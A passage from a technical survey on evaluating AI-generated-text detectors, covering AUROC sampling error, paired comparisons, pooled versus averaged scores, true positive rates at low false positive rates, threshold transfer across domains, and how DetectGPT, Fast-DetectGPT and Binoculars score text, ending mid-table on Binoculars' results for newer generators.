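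Bao and colleagues tested detectors on ChatGPT's medical answers, using 150 human and 150 ChatGPT texts. The three highest AUROCs were 0.902 (Fast-DetectGPT), 0.880 (GPTZero) and 0.878 (average log probability). With samples this small, differences of about 0.02 may be noise, but DetectGPT's score of 0.744 on the same texts is too low to be explained by chance. Averages over several domains are more precise, since three domains with 150 texts of each kind give about as much information as one with 450.

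Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a researcher needs to tell two AUROCs apart. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.900 and 0.925 requires 960 positive and 960 negative cases per method, if each method is tested on a separate set of cases. Even much larger tests can leave detectors nearly tied. Zhao and colleagues used 16,000 human-written and 16,000 AI-generated texts, and the detectors in sixth, seventh and eighth place scored 0.604, 0.603 and 0.600.

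The standard error covers only the variation that comes from which texts were sampled. Changing the prompt, sampling settings or generator can shift the AUROC by much more, as it did when Wang and colleagues added instructions to their prompts.

### Comparing detectors on the same texts

The figure of 960 doesn't quite fit detector benchmarks, because all the detectors in a table usually score the same texts. If the sample happens to include several formulaic human reports, most detectors will do worse than they otherwise would. Their errors go up and down together, and part of the luck cancels when a researcher subtracts one AUROC from another. With *r* for the correlation between the two AUROCs, the standard error of the difference is

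SE(difference) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂ )

Suppose the two detectors' AUROCs differ by 0.04 and each has a standard error of 0.018. If the AUROCs are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), the standard error of the difference is 0.025, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. If *r* = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.018, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* calls it a methodological error to treat the two cases alike, because ignoring the correlation makes real differences harder to detect.

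Hanley and McNeil warned in 1982 that the sample sizes they had calculated were unsuitable for paired data, such as two detectors' scores on the same texts. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (Hanley and McNeil, 1983) provided a table for estimating the correlation between the two AUROCs, assuming that the scores are normally distributed. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) introduced a test that doesn't need this assumption and is now standard.

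DeLong's test calculates the share of human texts that each machine text outscores, and the share of machine texts that outscore each human text. In the eight-text example, the machine texts outscore 50%, 75%, 100% and 100% of the human texts, and the average of these shares is the AUROC, 0.8125. The more the shares for each kind of text vary, the larger the standard error. Here it is about 0.17, so we can learn very little about a detector from eight texts. To compare two detectors, the test calculates the shares for both and measures whether the texts with low shares for one also have low shares for the other.

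Another approach is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test texts many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the AUROC each time. Tang and colleagues used it to put 95% intervals around their results, and their new detector's interval lay above those of all seven competing detectors on each of three benchmarks. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test, because a paired difference between two detectors can be real even when their separate intervals overlap.

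### Averaged and pooled AUROC

Most papers test several domains and want one figure for each detector. They can calculate an AUROC for each domain and take the mean, or they can put all the texts together and calculate a single pooled AUROC. The results can differ widely. Here is an invented detector that works perfectly within each domain:

| Domain | Human scores | Machine scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
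| News | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0.75 |

The mean of the per-domain AUROCs is 1.00, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The detector scores every story above every news text, so the human stories outscore the machine-written news, which makes four of the 16 pairs wrong. The number of pairs that mix domains rises with the number of domains. In the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, which has four domains of equal size, three quarters of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare texts from different domains.

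*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, by Forman and Scholz, gives a real example from sorting documents by subject. Forman and Scholz split a collection into four parts and tested each part with a classifier trained on the other three. The four AUROCs were 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87, with a mean of 0.92, but a single AUROC calculated from all the scores together was only 0.80, because the four classifiers put their scores at different levels. Forman and Scholz recommend the mean because researchers who use AUROC usually care about ranking and don't intend to penalise a classifier for inconsistent levels.

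The inconsistency matters for an AI-text detection service that applies one threshold to everything its users upload. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, the commercial detector OriginalityAI had an AUROC of at least 0.984 on Claude Opus 4's writing in each of six genres, but its best threshold was 0.0032 for novels and 0.7202 for résumés. It missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre when each genre had its own threshold, but 37% overall with a single threshold of 0.5. The separate thresholds make the detector look slightly better than it is, because Jabarian and Imas chose them on the same texts they tested, but that can't explain a gap this large.

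*READER* (2026) found the same weakness in various existing detectors. Its own detector, which needs no threshold, beat them by 5 to 15 percentage points of accuracy when each used its best threshold for each domain, and by 20 to 40 points when each used one threshold for all domains. But pooling the domains barely lowers AUROC for some detectors. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Binoculars had a mean AUROC of 0.596 over the four domains and a pooled AUROC of 0.590.

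Pooled AUROC is a better guide for a service that receives all kinds of writing, while a teacher who marks only essays should get more use from the AUROC for essays alone. Tables should be labeled to show which kind they give.

Even a mean AUROC depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. Tang and colleagues weight their three benchmarks equally, although one has 6,000 texts of each kind and the other two have 2,000. Among the older detectors in their table, Lastde++ scores slightly higher than NTS on two of the three benchmarks, but NTS has the higher mean, 0.779 to 0.768, because it leads by more on the third.

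### Relative improvement

Papers that introduce a new detector sometimes report its gain as a "relative improvement":

relative improvement = (new − old) / (1 − old)

Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT raised the average AUROC on five openly available generators to 0.9887, from 0.9554 for DetectGPT. DetectGPT therefore put 4.46% of pairs in the wrong order and Fast-DetectGPT 1.13%, which is 74.7% fewer errors. In their conclusion, they describe this as an improvement in detection accuracy of approximately 75%, which a reader could easily take to mean that the detector catches 75% more machine texts.

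Readers can tell little about the size of the gain from the percentage unless the starting point appears next to it. On ChatGPT's texts, the average rose from 0.8223 to 0.9615. That gain is about four times as large as 0.0333, but the relative improvement is similar, at 78.3%. From a starting point of 0.70, a gain of 0.0333 would have been a relative improvement of 11%.

When AUROCs are close to 1, the formula for relative improvement can turn noise into a large percentage. With each generator scoring its own texts, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.9982 on GPT-2's stories and DetectGPT reached 0.9962. That is a relative improvement of 53%, but the absolute gain is 0.002, about one standard error of DetectGPT's AUROC with 500 texts of each kind. On GPT-Neo 2.7B's news articles, DetectGPT scored higher, 0.9914 to 0.9885, and the formula turns that difference of 0.003 into a 34% decline for Fast-DetectGPT.

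## What AUROC hides: detection at a low false positive rate

AUROC is a detector's average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one threshold. A teacher who may accuse a student of cheating needs a threshold that flags almost no human texts. False positive rates below 1%, at the left end of the ROC curve, have only one hundredth of the weight in the average, so a detector that catches no AI texts at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99.

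When few people cheat, false positives make up a larger share of a detector's flags. If 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector that catches 90% of them flags 45 machine texts. It also flags about 10 human texts if its false positive rate is 1%, or 95 if the rate is 10%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh writing. With the same 5% share of machine texts, 93% of the texts flagged by one trained detector would be human-written.

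Garland (2026) argues mathematically in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector that uses only the text and catches a useful share of machine writing must also flag some honest students' work. Students write in many ways, some of them close to a language model's, and the assessor usually doesn't know how a particular student writes. Better engineering can't remove this overlap, so Garland recommends against using scores as the only evidence of misconduct.

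Detectors can't avoid false positives entirely, so researchers often report the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that at most 1% (or 5%) of the human texts score above it, then measure the share of machine texts that do. They also call this rate recall, or write it as TPR@1%FPR.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detectors A and B each score 100 human and 100 machine texts. A scores 90 machine texts above every human text and the other 10 below every human text. B scores 10 human texts above every machine text and the other 90 below every machine text. Each detector puts 9,000 of the 10,000 human-machine pairs in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.90.

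| Highest false positive rate the user accepts | Machine texts A catches | Machine texts B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |

A 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm. A catches 90 machine texts without any false alarms. B catches none at that rate, because its ten highest scores all belong to human texts. B is the better choice for someone who can accept losing a tenth of the human texts, such as a researcher removing machine writing from a collection of web pages. A would leave 10 machine texts in the collection unless the researcher threw out every human text too.

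Real detectors differ in the same way, though by less. On DetectRL-X, one of the three benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used, three detectors had AUROCs of 0.727 but caught 19.9%, 21.8% and 25.3% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. AUROC can also make a detector look worse than it is. On GEN, another of the benchmarks, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, but it caught 26.5% of machine texts at the same false positive rate, where guessing would catch 5%. This is probably because GEN mixes texts from eight generators, and several older detectors ranked some generators' texts below the human ones, as the average log probability did with GPT-OSS-20B.

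### How many human texts a low rate needs

In 2023, Bao and colleagues reported Fast-DetectGPT's detection rates at low false positive rates as well as its AUROC. On ChatGPT's stories, where its AUROC was 0.992, it caught 87% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate and 98% at 10%. On GPT-4's stories, it caught 89% at a false positive rate just under 10%. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for ChatGPT, 80% at a 1% false positive rate, perhaps because that figure covers more than stories.

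That test had 150 human stories, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one to be misclassified as machine-written. The threshold therefore depends on the second-highest human score. If the sample had included one more human story that looked machine-written, the threshold would have been higher and the 87% might have been much lower.

Showing that a detector has a very low false positive rate takes many human texts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that the detector flags none of *n* unrelated human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So a researcher needs about 3,000 human texts with no false positives to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. A detector that flags none of 150 human texts could still have a false positive rate of about 2%.

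Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated setting a threshold from a limited sample. They drew artificial scores for human texts, set a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate, and measured the actual rate on 100,000 further texts. They repeated this 200 times for each sample size.

| Human texts used to set the threshold | Actual false positive rate (middle 95% of repeats) |
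|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

The average was close to 1% in every row, but an operator sets a threshold only once, and the result can differ from that average. With 100 texts, the threshold is the highest human score in the sample, and with fewer than 99 their method gives no threshold. Some recent studies use much larger samples. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 30,925 human abstracts, and Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, set thresholds on about 80,000 human web documents.

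Uncertainty in the threshold also makes the true positive rate uncertain. On HART, a benchmark with 2,000 texts of each kind, Tang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.758 for the average log probability, with a 95% interval from 0.743 to 0.773. At a 5% false positive rate, the same detector caught 15.2% of machine texts, but the interval ran from 8.3% to 24.3%. Many machine texts scored close to the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold greatly changed the number caught.

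### When the test texts come from somewhere new

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise researchers who publish a benchmark together with a detector, as they often do, and show that it beats OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector, which was not trained on the new benchmark. Shen and colleagues instead trained an ordinary RoBERTa on each benchmark's training texts. It roughly matched or beat the specialised detectors on four benchmarks. On peer reviews by GPT-4o, for example, it caught all the machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the detector designed for that benchmark caught 63.5%.

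They then tested each trained detector on the other benchmarks. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, and FAID's training texts are student theses and paper abstracts. MAGE covers ten domains and 27 generators, and MIRAGE covers five domains and 17 generators. Each cell below shows the AUROC and then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
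|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

On FAID, the detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 but caught only 4.2% of machine texts. The detector trained on IntelLabs had a lower AUROC, 0.785, but caught eight times as many. On peer reviews, the detectors trained on FAID and MAGE differed by only 0.018 in AUROC but by 30 percentage points in the share of machine texts they caught. Extra training material didn't solve the problem. After training on the other three benchmarks together, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.610 on MAGE. Transfer can work well, though. On HC3's questions and answers, the detector trained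 on MAGE averaged an AUROC of 0.988 and a detection rate of 89.6%.

In a milder test that changed only the domain, Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.982 when the training texts covered all ten domains. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell much further, from 80.1% to 58.8%. The two measures also ranked domains differently. WritingPrompts stories had a higher AUROC than scientific writing (0.971 to 0.953), but at the 1% false positive rate the detector caught 55.2% of the machine-written stories and 72.0% of the machine-written scientific texts. Each domain had at most 500 human test texts, so at most five of them set the 1% threshold, and Shen and colleagues ran this experiment with a single random seed. These limits probably matter little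 for the average drop, but they make the gaps between individual domains less certain.

The detector outputs the probability that a text is machine-written. It gave 3,019 (60.4%) of the 5,000 human texts from unseen domains a probability of 0.95 or more. It gave 99.4% of all 10,000 texts a probability either above 0.95 or below 0.05, but only 69% of these confident predictions were correct. Nearly all the errors were human texts classified as machine-written.

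A detector can have an average AUROC of 0.934 and still fail this way because AUROC measures only how often a machine-written text scores higher than a human one. If a human story scores 0.97 and a machine-written one scores 0.999, AUROC counts the pair as correct, but anyone who flags texts above 0.95 would flag both. Shen and colleagues credit evaluation at a low false positive rate with exposing the problem, but it exposes only part of it, because they set the 1% threshold for each unseen domain using that domain's own human texts. The 58.8% figure therefore applies to a user who already has a collection of reliably human texts from the new domain. Someone who kept the old threshold would see far more false alarms.

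They also tried a fix that needs only ten labelled human and ten labelled machine texts from the new domain. They trained a second RoBERTa on a series of domains to adapt from a few examples, then adapted it to the new domain and combined its probabilities with the first detector's. The combination gives the first detector more weight the further its probability is from 0.5. Since that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, the second detector can change the combined score only slightly, but a slight change can reorder texts whose scores are clustered near 1, where the strict threshold lies. The average true positive rate rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, while AUROC rose by only 0.013.

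### Why a threshold set on one domain can fail on another

Most users have no labelled texts from the domain they are checking, so they must set the threshold in advance. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) simulates this situation by choosing each detector's threshold on one dataset and keeping it for every later test.

Tang and colleagues did the same with thresholds that gave a false positive rate of about 5% on GEN's development texts. On HART, Binoculars flagged 6.6% of human texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 3.7%. On DetectRL-X, the same thresholds flagged 30.2% and 24.9% of human texts, while Tang and colleagues' own detector flagged 7.0%. With a threshold refitted to DetectRL-X's human texts, Binoculars caught 9.2% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. With the transferred threshold it caught 57.1%, so it would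 have seemed to work well to a user even though it wrongly flagged nearly a third of human texts.

Thresholds fail to transfer because human texts from different domains have different typical scores. Janga and Zhan set one threshold on a mixture of encyclopedia passages, news and product reviews, aiming for a 5% false positive rate overall. On 50-token passages, a detector using average log probability flagged 13.2% of the human Wikipedia text and 0.8% of the human news. Encyclopedia writing is presumably more predictable to a language model, so more of it scores above a shared threshold.

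Length matters as well. Many scores are averages over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more from text to text, so more human texts stray over the line. If the typical human score stays the same, Janga and Zhan's formula for the false positive rate at length *n* is

FPR = 1 − Φ( *z* × √(*n*/*n*₀) )

where *n*₀ is the length at which the operator set the threshold, *z* is the threshold's distance from the human average in standard deviations at that length, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 1% rate, *z* is 2.33. On texts a quarter as long, it shrinks to 1.16, and the rate becomes 12.2%. In their tests, a Binoculars threshold that should have given 5% on 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. The average log probability went the other way and flagged only 1.0%, because short passages give the scoring model little context and human texts look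 less predictable to it. The price there is that the detector misses more machine texts.

Default thresholds carry the same risk. Rajendhran and colleagues ran detectors at their default thresholds on 19 sets of human writing. On average, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.0% of the human texts, RADAR 17.4% and Binoculars 1.0%, while the commercial detector Pangram 4 flagged 0.3%. Resetting the threshold can work when operators have human texts of the right kind. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, zero-shot detectors with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on Kazakh human texts flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new Kazakh human texts, but they missed much of the machine text.

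### Scoring stability

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, proposed a single score that combines detection at low false positive rates with stability across kinds of text. Their benchmark has 87,500 human texts in seven writing styles, and seven openly available generators each rephrased all of them.

The first part of the number is a weighted AUROC. Plain AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, but here the weight halves with each increase of five percentage points in the false positive rate, so the true positive rate at 0% counts four times as much as the one at 10%. For the two invented detectors with an AUROC of 0.90, the weighted AUROC is 0.90 for A and 0.25 for B.

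The second part is a stability score. For each kind of text, Ayoobi and colleagues find the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates and note the false positive rate there. They then take the standard deviation σ of these rates:

stability = exp( −10 × ln 2 × σ )

The stability score is 1 if the rates don't vary, and a standard deviation of ten percentage points halves it. The final result is the average weighted AUROC multiplied by the stability score, so strong detection can't make up for poor stability.

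On texts by Llama 3.1 8B, Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.954 vs. 0.946). But Fast-DetectGPT had a higher weighted AUROC (0.803 vs. 0.740) and higher stability (0.605 vs. 0.552), and therefore a higher combined score (0.486 vs. 0.409). On Reddit texts, Binoculars had the highest AUROC of the seven detectors but the lowest combined score.

The weighted AUROC seems a clear improvement for people who worry about false accusations, but the stability score doesn't quite measure what its name suggests, because it uses the false positive rate at the best threshold for each kind of text. The invented detector from the discussion of pooled AUROC worked perfectly within each domain but scored every story above every news text. Its best threshold for each domain produces no false positives there, so σ is 0 and its stability is perfect. Yet its best threshold for news would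 flag every human story. Tang and colleagues measured this risk more directly by carrying one threshold unchanged to other benchmarks.

### Why AUROC is still worth reporting

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, use the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate as their main metric and keep AUROC as a secondary measure of how well the scores separate the two kinds of text. AUROC is worth keeping because it uses every text in the sample, which makes it much less noisy than a figure that depends on a handful of high-scoring human texts. With 600 human texts per domain, their 1% threshold depends on only six of them.

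AUROC is also more informative about weak detectors, whose true positive rates at a strict threshold are all near zero. When the Kazakh study reset the thresholds of five trained detectors for a 1% false positive rate, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts. One of the five had an AUROC of 0.292, so it was systematically scoring human texts above machine ones. Its recall alone would have shown only that it caught few machine texts.

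A low AUROC can be a sign that changing the threshold is unlikely to help. *CrisisFake* (2026) describes fourteen detector set-ups on disaster-related texts, with thresholds refitted to allow 5% false positives. The best caught 3.6% of the machine texts, because the human and machine scores overlapped almost completely. A low AUROC is not always a reliable sign, as Fast-DetectGPT's results on GEN show, but it is easy to check.

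A fixed false positive rate of 1% suits a disciplinary panel better than someone filtering spam, so a paper that reports detection only at that rate doesn't let other users compare detectors at the rates that suit them. Older papers seldom report detection at 1% for every detector and domain. Bao and colleagues report AUROC for a dozen detectors on three domains, so AUROC remains the main way to compare their results with later ones.

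## How zero-shot detectors score a text, and why newer generators weaken them

Zero-shot detectors turn the probabilities from a scoring model into one number per text. The oldest methods use only the probability or rank of each token, while DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare the text's probability with the value expected for alternative wordings drawn from a model. All of them rely on machine text being more predictable to the scoring model than human text is. Many recent generators weaken that pattern, and for a few of them the older methods tend to rate human text as more likely to be machine-written than the generated text.

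### Average log probability and log-rank

The simplest score is the average log probability per token, which many papers call "likelihood". Log-rank ignores the probabilities and uses each token's place in the scoring model's list of candidates, where the likeliest token has rank 1:

score = −(1/N) × Σ log(rank of token *i*)

The logarithm keeps one rare word, ranked perhaps 5,000th, from outweighing the rest of the text. In the earlier example of "salt and pepper", suppose the model ranked "salt" fourth among the words that could follow "add", and ranked each of the other two words first in its position. The ranks 4, 1 and 1 give a score of −(1.39 + 0 + 0)/3, or −0.46.

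Mitchell and colleagues compared the two scores on texts from five openly available generators, with each generator scoring its own texts. Log-rank had an average AUROC of 0.87 on both news and Wikipedia passages, while average log probability had 0.83 on news and 0.82 on Wikipedia. They could not test log-rank with GPT-3 because the score needs the model's complete list of candidates, which GPT-3's commercial service did not provide.

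Both scores share the weakness of perplexity, which is that a text can be predictable because of its subject.

### DetectGPT: comparing a text with rewrites of itself

DetectGPT deals with this problem by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of the same text, which have the same subject and style:

1. Hide random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone.
2. Have T5, a language model that fills gaps, put new words in the gaps.
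3. Repeat from the original text until there are 100 rewrites.
4. Calculate the log probability of the original and of every rewrite with the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log probability, and divide by the rewrites' standard deviation.

score = (log p(original) − average log p(rewrites)) / standard deviation of log p(rewrites)

If the original has a log probability of −400, and the rewrites average −415 with a standard deviation of 6, the score is 2.5, so the original is clearly more probable than its rewrites. Mitchell and colleagues found that this gap is typical of machine text. A model's own wording tends to be near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any change lowers the probability. Human writers don't choose words to suit the model, so a change to their text may lower the probability or raise it.

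The paper calls this property "curvature", because the drop measures how sharply the probability function bends downwards around the text. The comparison works only if the rewrites are sensible. Random words would make any text less probable, and filling the gaps with them led to poor detection. Filling the gaps with larger versions of T5 worked better than using smaller ones.

DetectGPT is slow because changing one word changes the probability of every later word, so the scoring model has to process the whole text again for each rewrite. When Bao and colleagues timed it on news articles from five generators, it took about 22 hours, compared with about four minutes for their own method, Fast-DetectGPT.

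### Fast-DetectGPT, worked on three tokens

Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text unchanged. At each position, it compares the token that is actually there with the other tokens the model could have chosen at that point. A language model computes all those probabilities in a single pass through the text. The score is

score = (Σ log p(token *i*) − Σ μ*ᵢ*) / √(Σ σ*ᵢ*²)

where μ*ᵢ* is the average log probability of the candidates at position *i*, each weighted by its own probability, and σ*ᵢ*² is their variance around that average. The calculation below uses invented probabilities for "salt and pepper" after "add".

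| Text so far | The model's candidates | Actual token | Its log probability | Average, μ | Variance, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | the 0.4, some 0.3, more 0.2, salt 0.1 | salt | −2.30 | −1.28 | 0.18 |
| add salt | and 0.5, to 0.3, or 0.2 | and | −0.69 | −1.03 | 0.13 |
| add salt and | pepper 0.8, stir 0.1, oil 0.1 | pepper | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | −3.22 | −2.95 | 1.01 |

In the second row, for example, the average is 0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−1.61), or −1.03. The score for the three tokens is (−3.22 + 2.95)/√1.01, or about −0.27. Together, the tokens are slightly less probable than the model's own choices would have been, mainly because "salt" was an unlikely continuation.

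Now suppose the model gave ten ingredients, including salt, a probability of 0.1 each after "add". The log probability of the text is still −3.22, so the average log probability doesn't change. But the average in the first row falls to −2.30, with a variance of zero, and the Fast-DetectGPT score rises to 0.83. "Salt" is now as likely as any other option, so its low probability no longer counts as a sign of a human writer.

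Bao and colleagues found that human passages usually score close to 0 and machine passages around 3. What a score of 0 means depends on the set-up, because one model can propose the alternatives while another scores them. If a single model wrote the text, proposed the alternatives and scored them, with no adjustment to its probabilities, its text would score about 0 on average and human text would score lower.

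When one model does both jobs, the numerator is the sum of two much older detectors, the text's log probability and its total entropy. The total entropy, −Σμ, is the scoring model's uncertainty added up over all positions. In the first version of the example, the log probability is −3.22 and the entropy is 2.95.

### Binoculars: a ratio from two related models

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), by Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, starts from the same weakness of perplexity. A prompt can lead a model to use words that rarely occur together, for example by asking for a story about a capybara who works as an astrophysicist. The answer will have high perplexity even though a machine wrote it, because the detector doesn't see the prompt that made those words likely. *DACTYL* (2025), which introduces a detection dataset, calls this the "capybara" problem.

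Binoculars uses two similar models and divides one measure of surprise by another:

score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The log perplexity is the average of −log p(token) under the first model. The log cross-perplexity is the surprise that the second model would show, on average, at tokens drawn from the first model's predictions for the same positions:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ᵥ* p₁(*v*) × log p₂(*v*)

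where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary, and p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the next token. If an unusual subject makes a passage hard to predict, both the top and the bottom of the fraction rise, so much of the effect cancels.

In the simplified case where both models are identical, the cross-perplexity equals the entropy. The first version of the "salt and pepper" example then has a ratio of 3.22/2.95, or 1.09, and the version with ten equally likely ingredients has 3.22/3.97, or 0.81. A low ratio indicates machine text, so researchers negate the score before they calculate an AUROC. The usual pair of models is Falcon-7B, released in 2023, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions.

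Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT compute their scores from nearly the same quantities and give similar results. Tang and colleagues ran both with the Falcon pair on three benchmarks, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.01 on each.

### Scoring with a model that didn't write the text

DetectGPT's argument about peaks applies to the generator's own probabilities, and another model's probabilities may peak elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B. Each model scored texts generated by all three, which made nine pairings, with 200 samples from news, Wikipedia passages and stories. DetectGPT did best in the three pairings where a model scored its own texts. Averaged over the three generators, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scoring models than the larger GPT-J.

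Bao and colleagues' tests give the cost for each generator. The table below shows AUROC averaged over news, Wikipedia passages and stories.

| Generator | DetectGPT, generator scoring | DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, generator scoring | Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
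| GPT-J | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.975 | 0.940 |

DetectGPT's AUROC on GPT-2's texts fell by 0.14 when GPT-Neo did the scoring, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell by 0.013. The comparison slightly favors Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-J's texts, because GPT-J supplied the alternative tokens in the last column, which gave the detector some access to the generator. But Fast-DetectGPT also lost much less than DetectGPT on texts from GPT-2 and OPT, where it had no such access.

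Researchers would always score a text with the model that generated it if they could. GPT-3's commercial service returned the probabilities this requires, but DetectGPT needed about 100 paid requests for every passage. ChatGPT's service did not return probabilities. Once ChatGPT and similar closed models produced most of the text that people wanted to check, researchers had to use openly available models to score it instead. Bao and colleagues suggested that the companies running closed models could calculate the Fast-DetectGPT score themselves and return it with little extra computing.

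Researchers still disagree about what makes a good stand-in for the generator. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) repeats the common view that zero-shot detectors need a scoring model that closely resembles the generator. But in the tests reported in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023), it didn't matter much whether the two models had similar sizes or training data, and small or partly trained models worked best overall. On ChatGPT's texts, OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.81, while GPT-J, which is nearly 50 times as large, reached 0.45.

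The scoring model's size mattered less in *Detecting the Machine*, which used plain perplexity. On answers by ChatGPT, the smallest GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.910 and the largest 0.892, but on answers by Mistral-7B the largest did better, with 0.931 against 0.907. Some newer methods are also fairly tolerant of a change in scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a zero-shot detector that shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 as the scoring model raised the detector's false positive rate by 0.061 and hurt it most on multilingual texts, but didn't change its rank among its main competitors. No simple rule for choosing a scoring model fits all these results, so a zero-shot detector's AUROC always describes a method paired with a particular scoring model.

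Scoring a text with its own generator is also quite different from asking a chatbot whether it wrote the text. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the machine answers for one of the test sets in *Detecting the Machine*. When prompted to judge whether texts were machine-written, the same model had an AUROC between 0.363 and 0.540. The probabilities a model assigns to a text can contain evidence that the model doesn't use when it answers a question in words.

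### Has the perplexity signal reversed?

*Detecting the Machine*, from March 2026, found that machine text was easier to predict than human text, although its term for the result, a "polarity inversion" in perplexity, could suggest the reverse. With the largest GPT-2 as the scoring model, median perplexity was 26.4 for human answers and 6.4 for ChatGPT's on one test set, and 25.1 for human answers and 10.0 for Mistral's on the other. Across five scoring models, the median for machine text was between 24% and 45% of the median for human text. Gehrmann and colleagues described the same pattern for GPT-2 in 2019.

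Raw perplexity does worse than guessing as a detector score only because it counts high perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Counting low perplexity instead gives an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.93. The test used only two generators, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, so it can't show how current generators affect perplexity. The paper lists newer models as future work.

Tang and colleagues' contrasting results for GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B show that the signal does reverse on some newer generators. Five of the older detectors scored below an AUROC of 0.5 on the same five of GEN's eight generators, and above 0.5 on the other three. The signal's direction therefore varies by generator, so a user who doesn't know the generator can't tell which way to read the score.

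### Binoculars against eight generators

The most direct test of a zero-shot detector on successive models is David's University of Waterloo thesis, which compared Binoculars with trained RoBERTa detectors. Four OpenAI and four Anthropic models wrote from the same kinds of assignment at a temperature of 1. The human texts came from the same collections throughout, so the results for different generators are fairly comparable.

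The table below shows Binoculars' true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and its AUROC where the thesis gives one. David used no news texts for the Anthropic models.

| Generator (release) | Academic: caught | Academic: AUROC | News: caught | News: AUROC | Stories: caught | Stories: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 62% | 0.99 | 41% | 0.99 | 99% | 0.99 |
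| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0% | 0.88 | 1% | 0.97 | 40% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0% | 0.93 | 9% | 0.85 | 27% | 0.91 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 0% | 0.80 | 11% | 0.95 | 30% | 0.97 |
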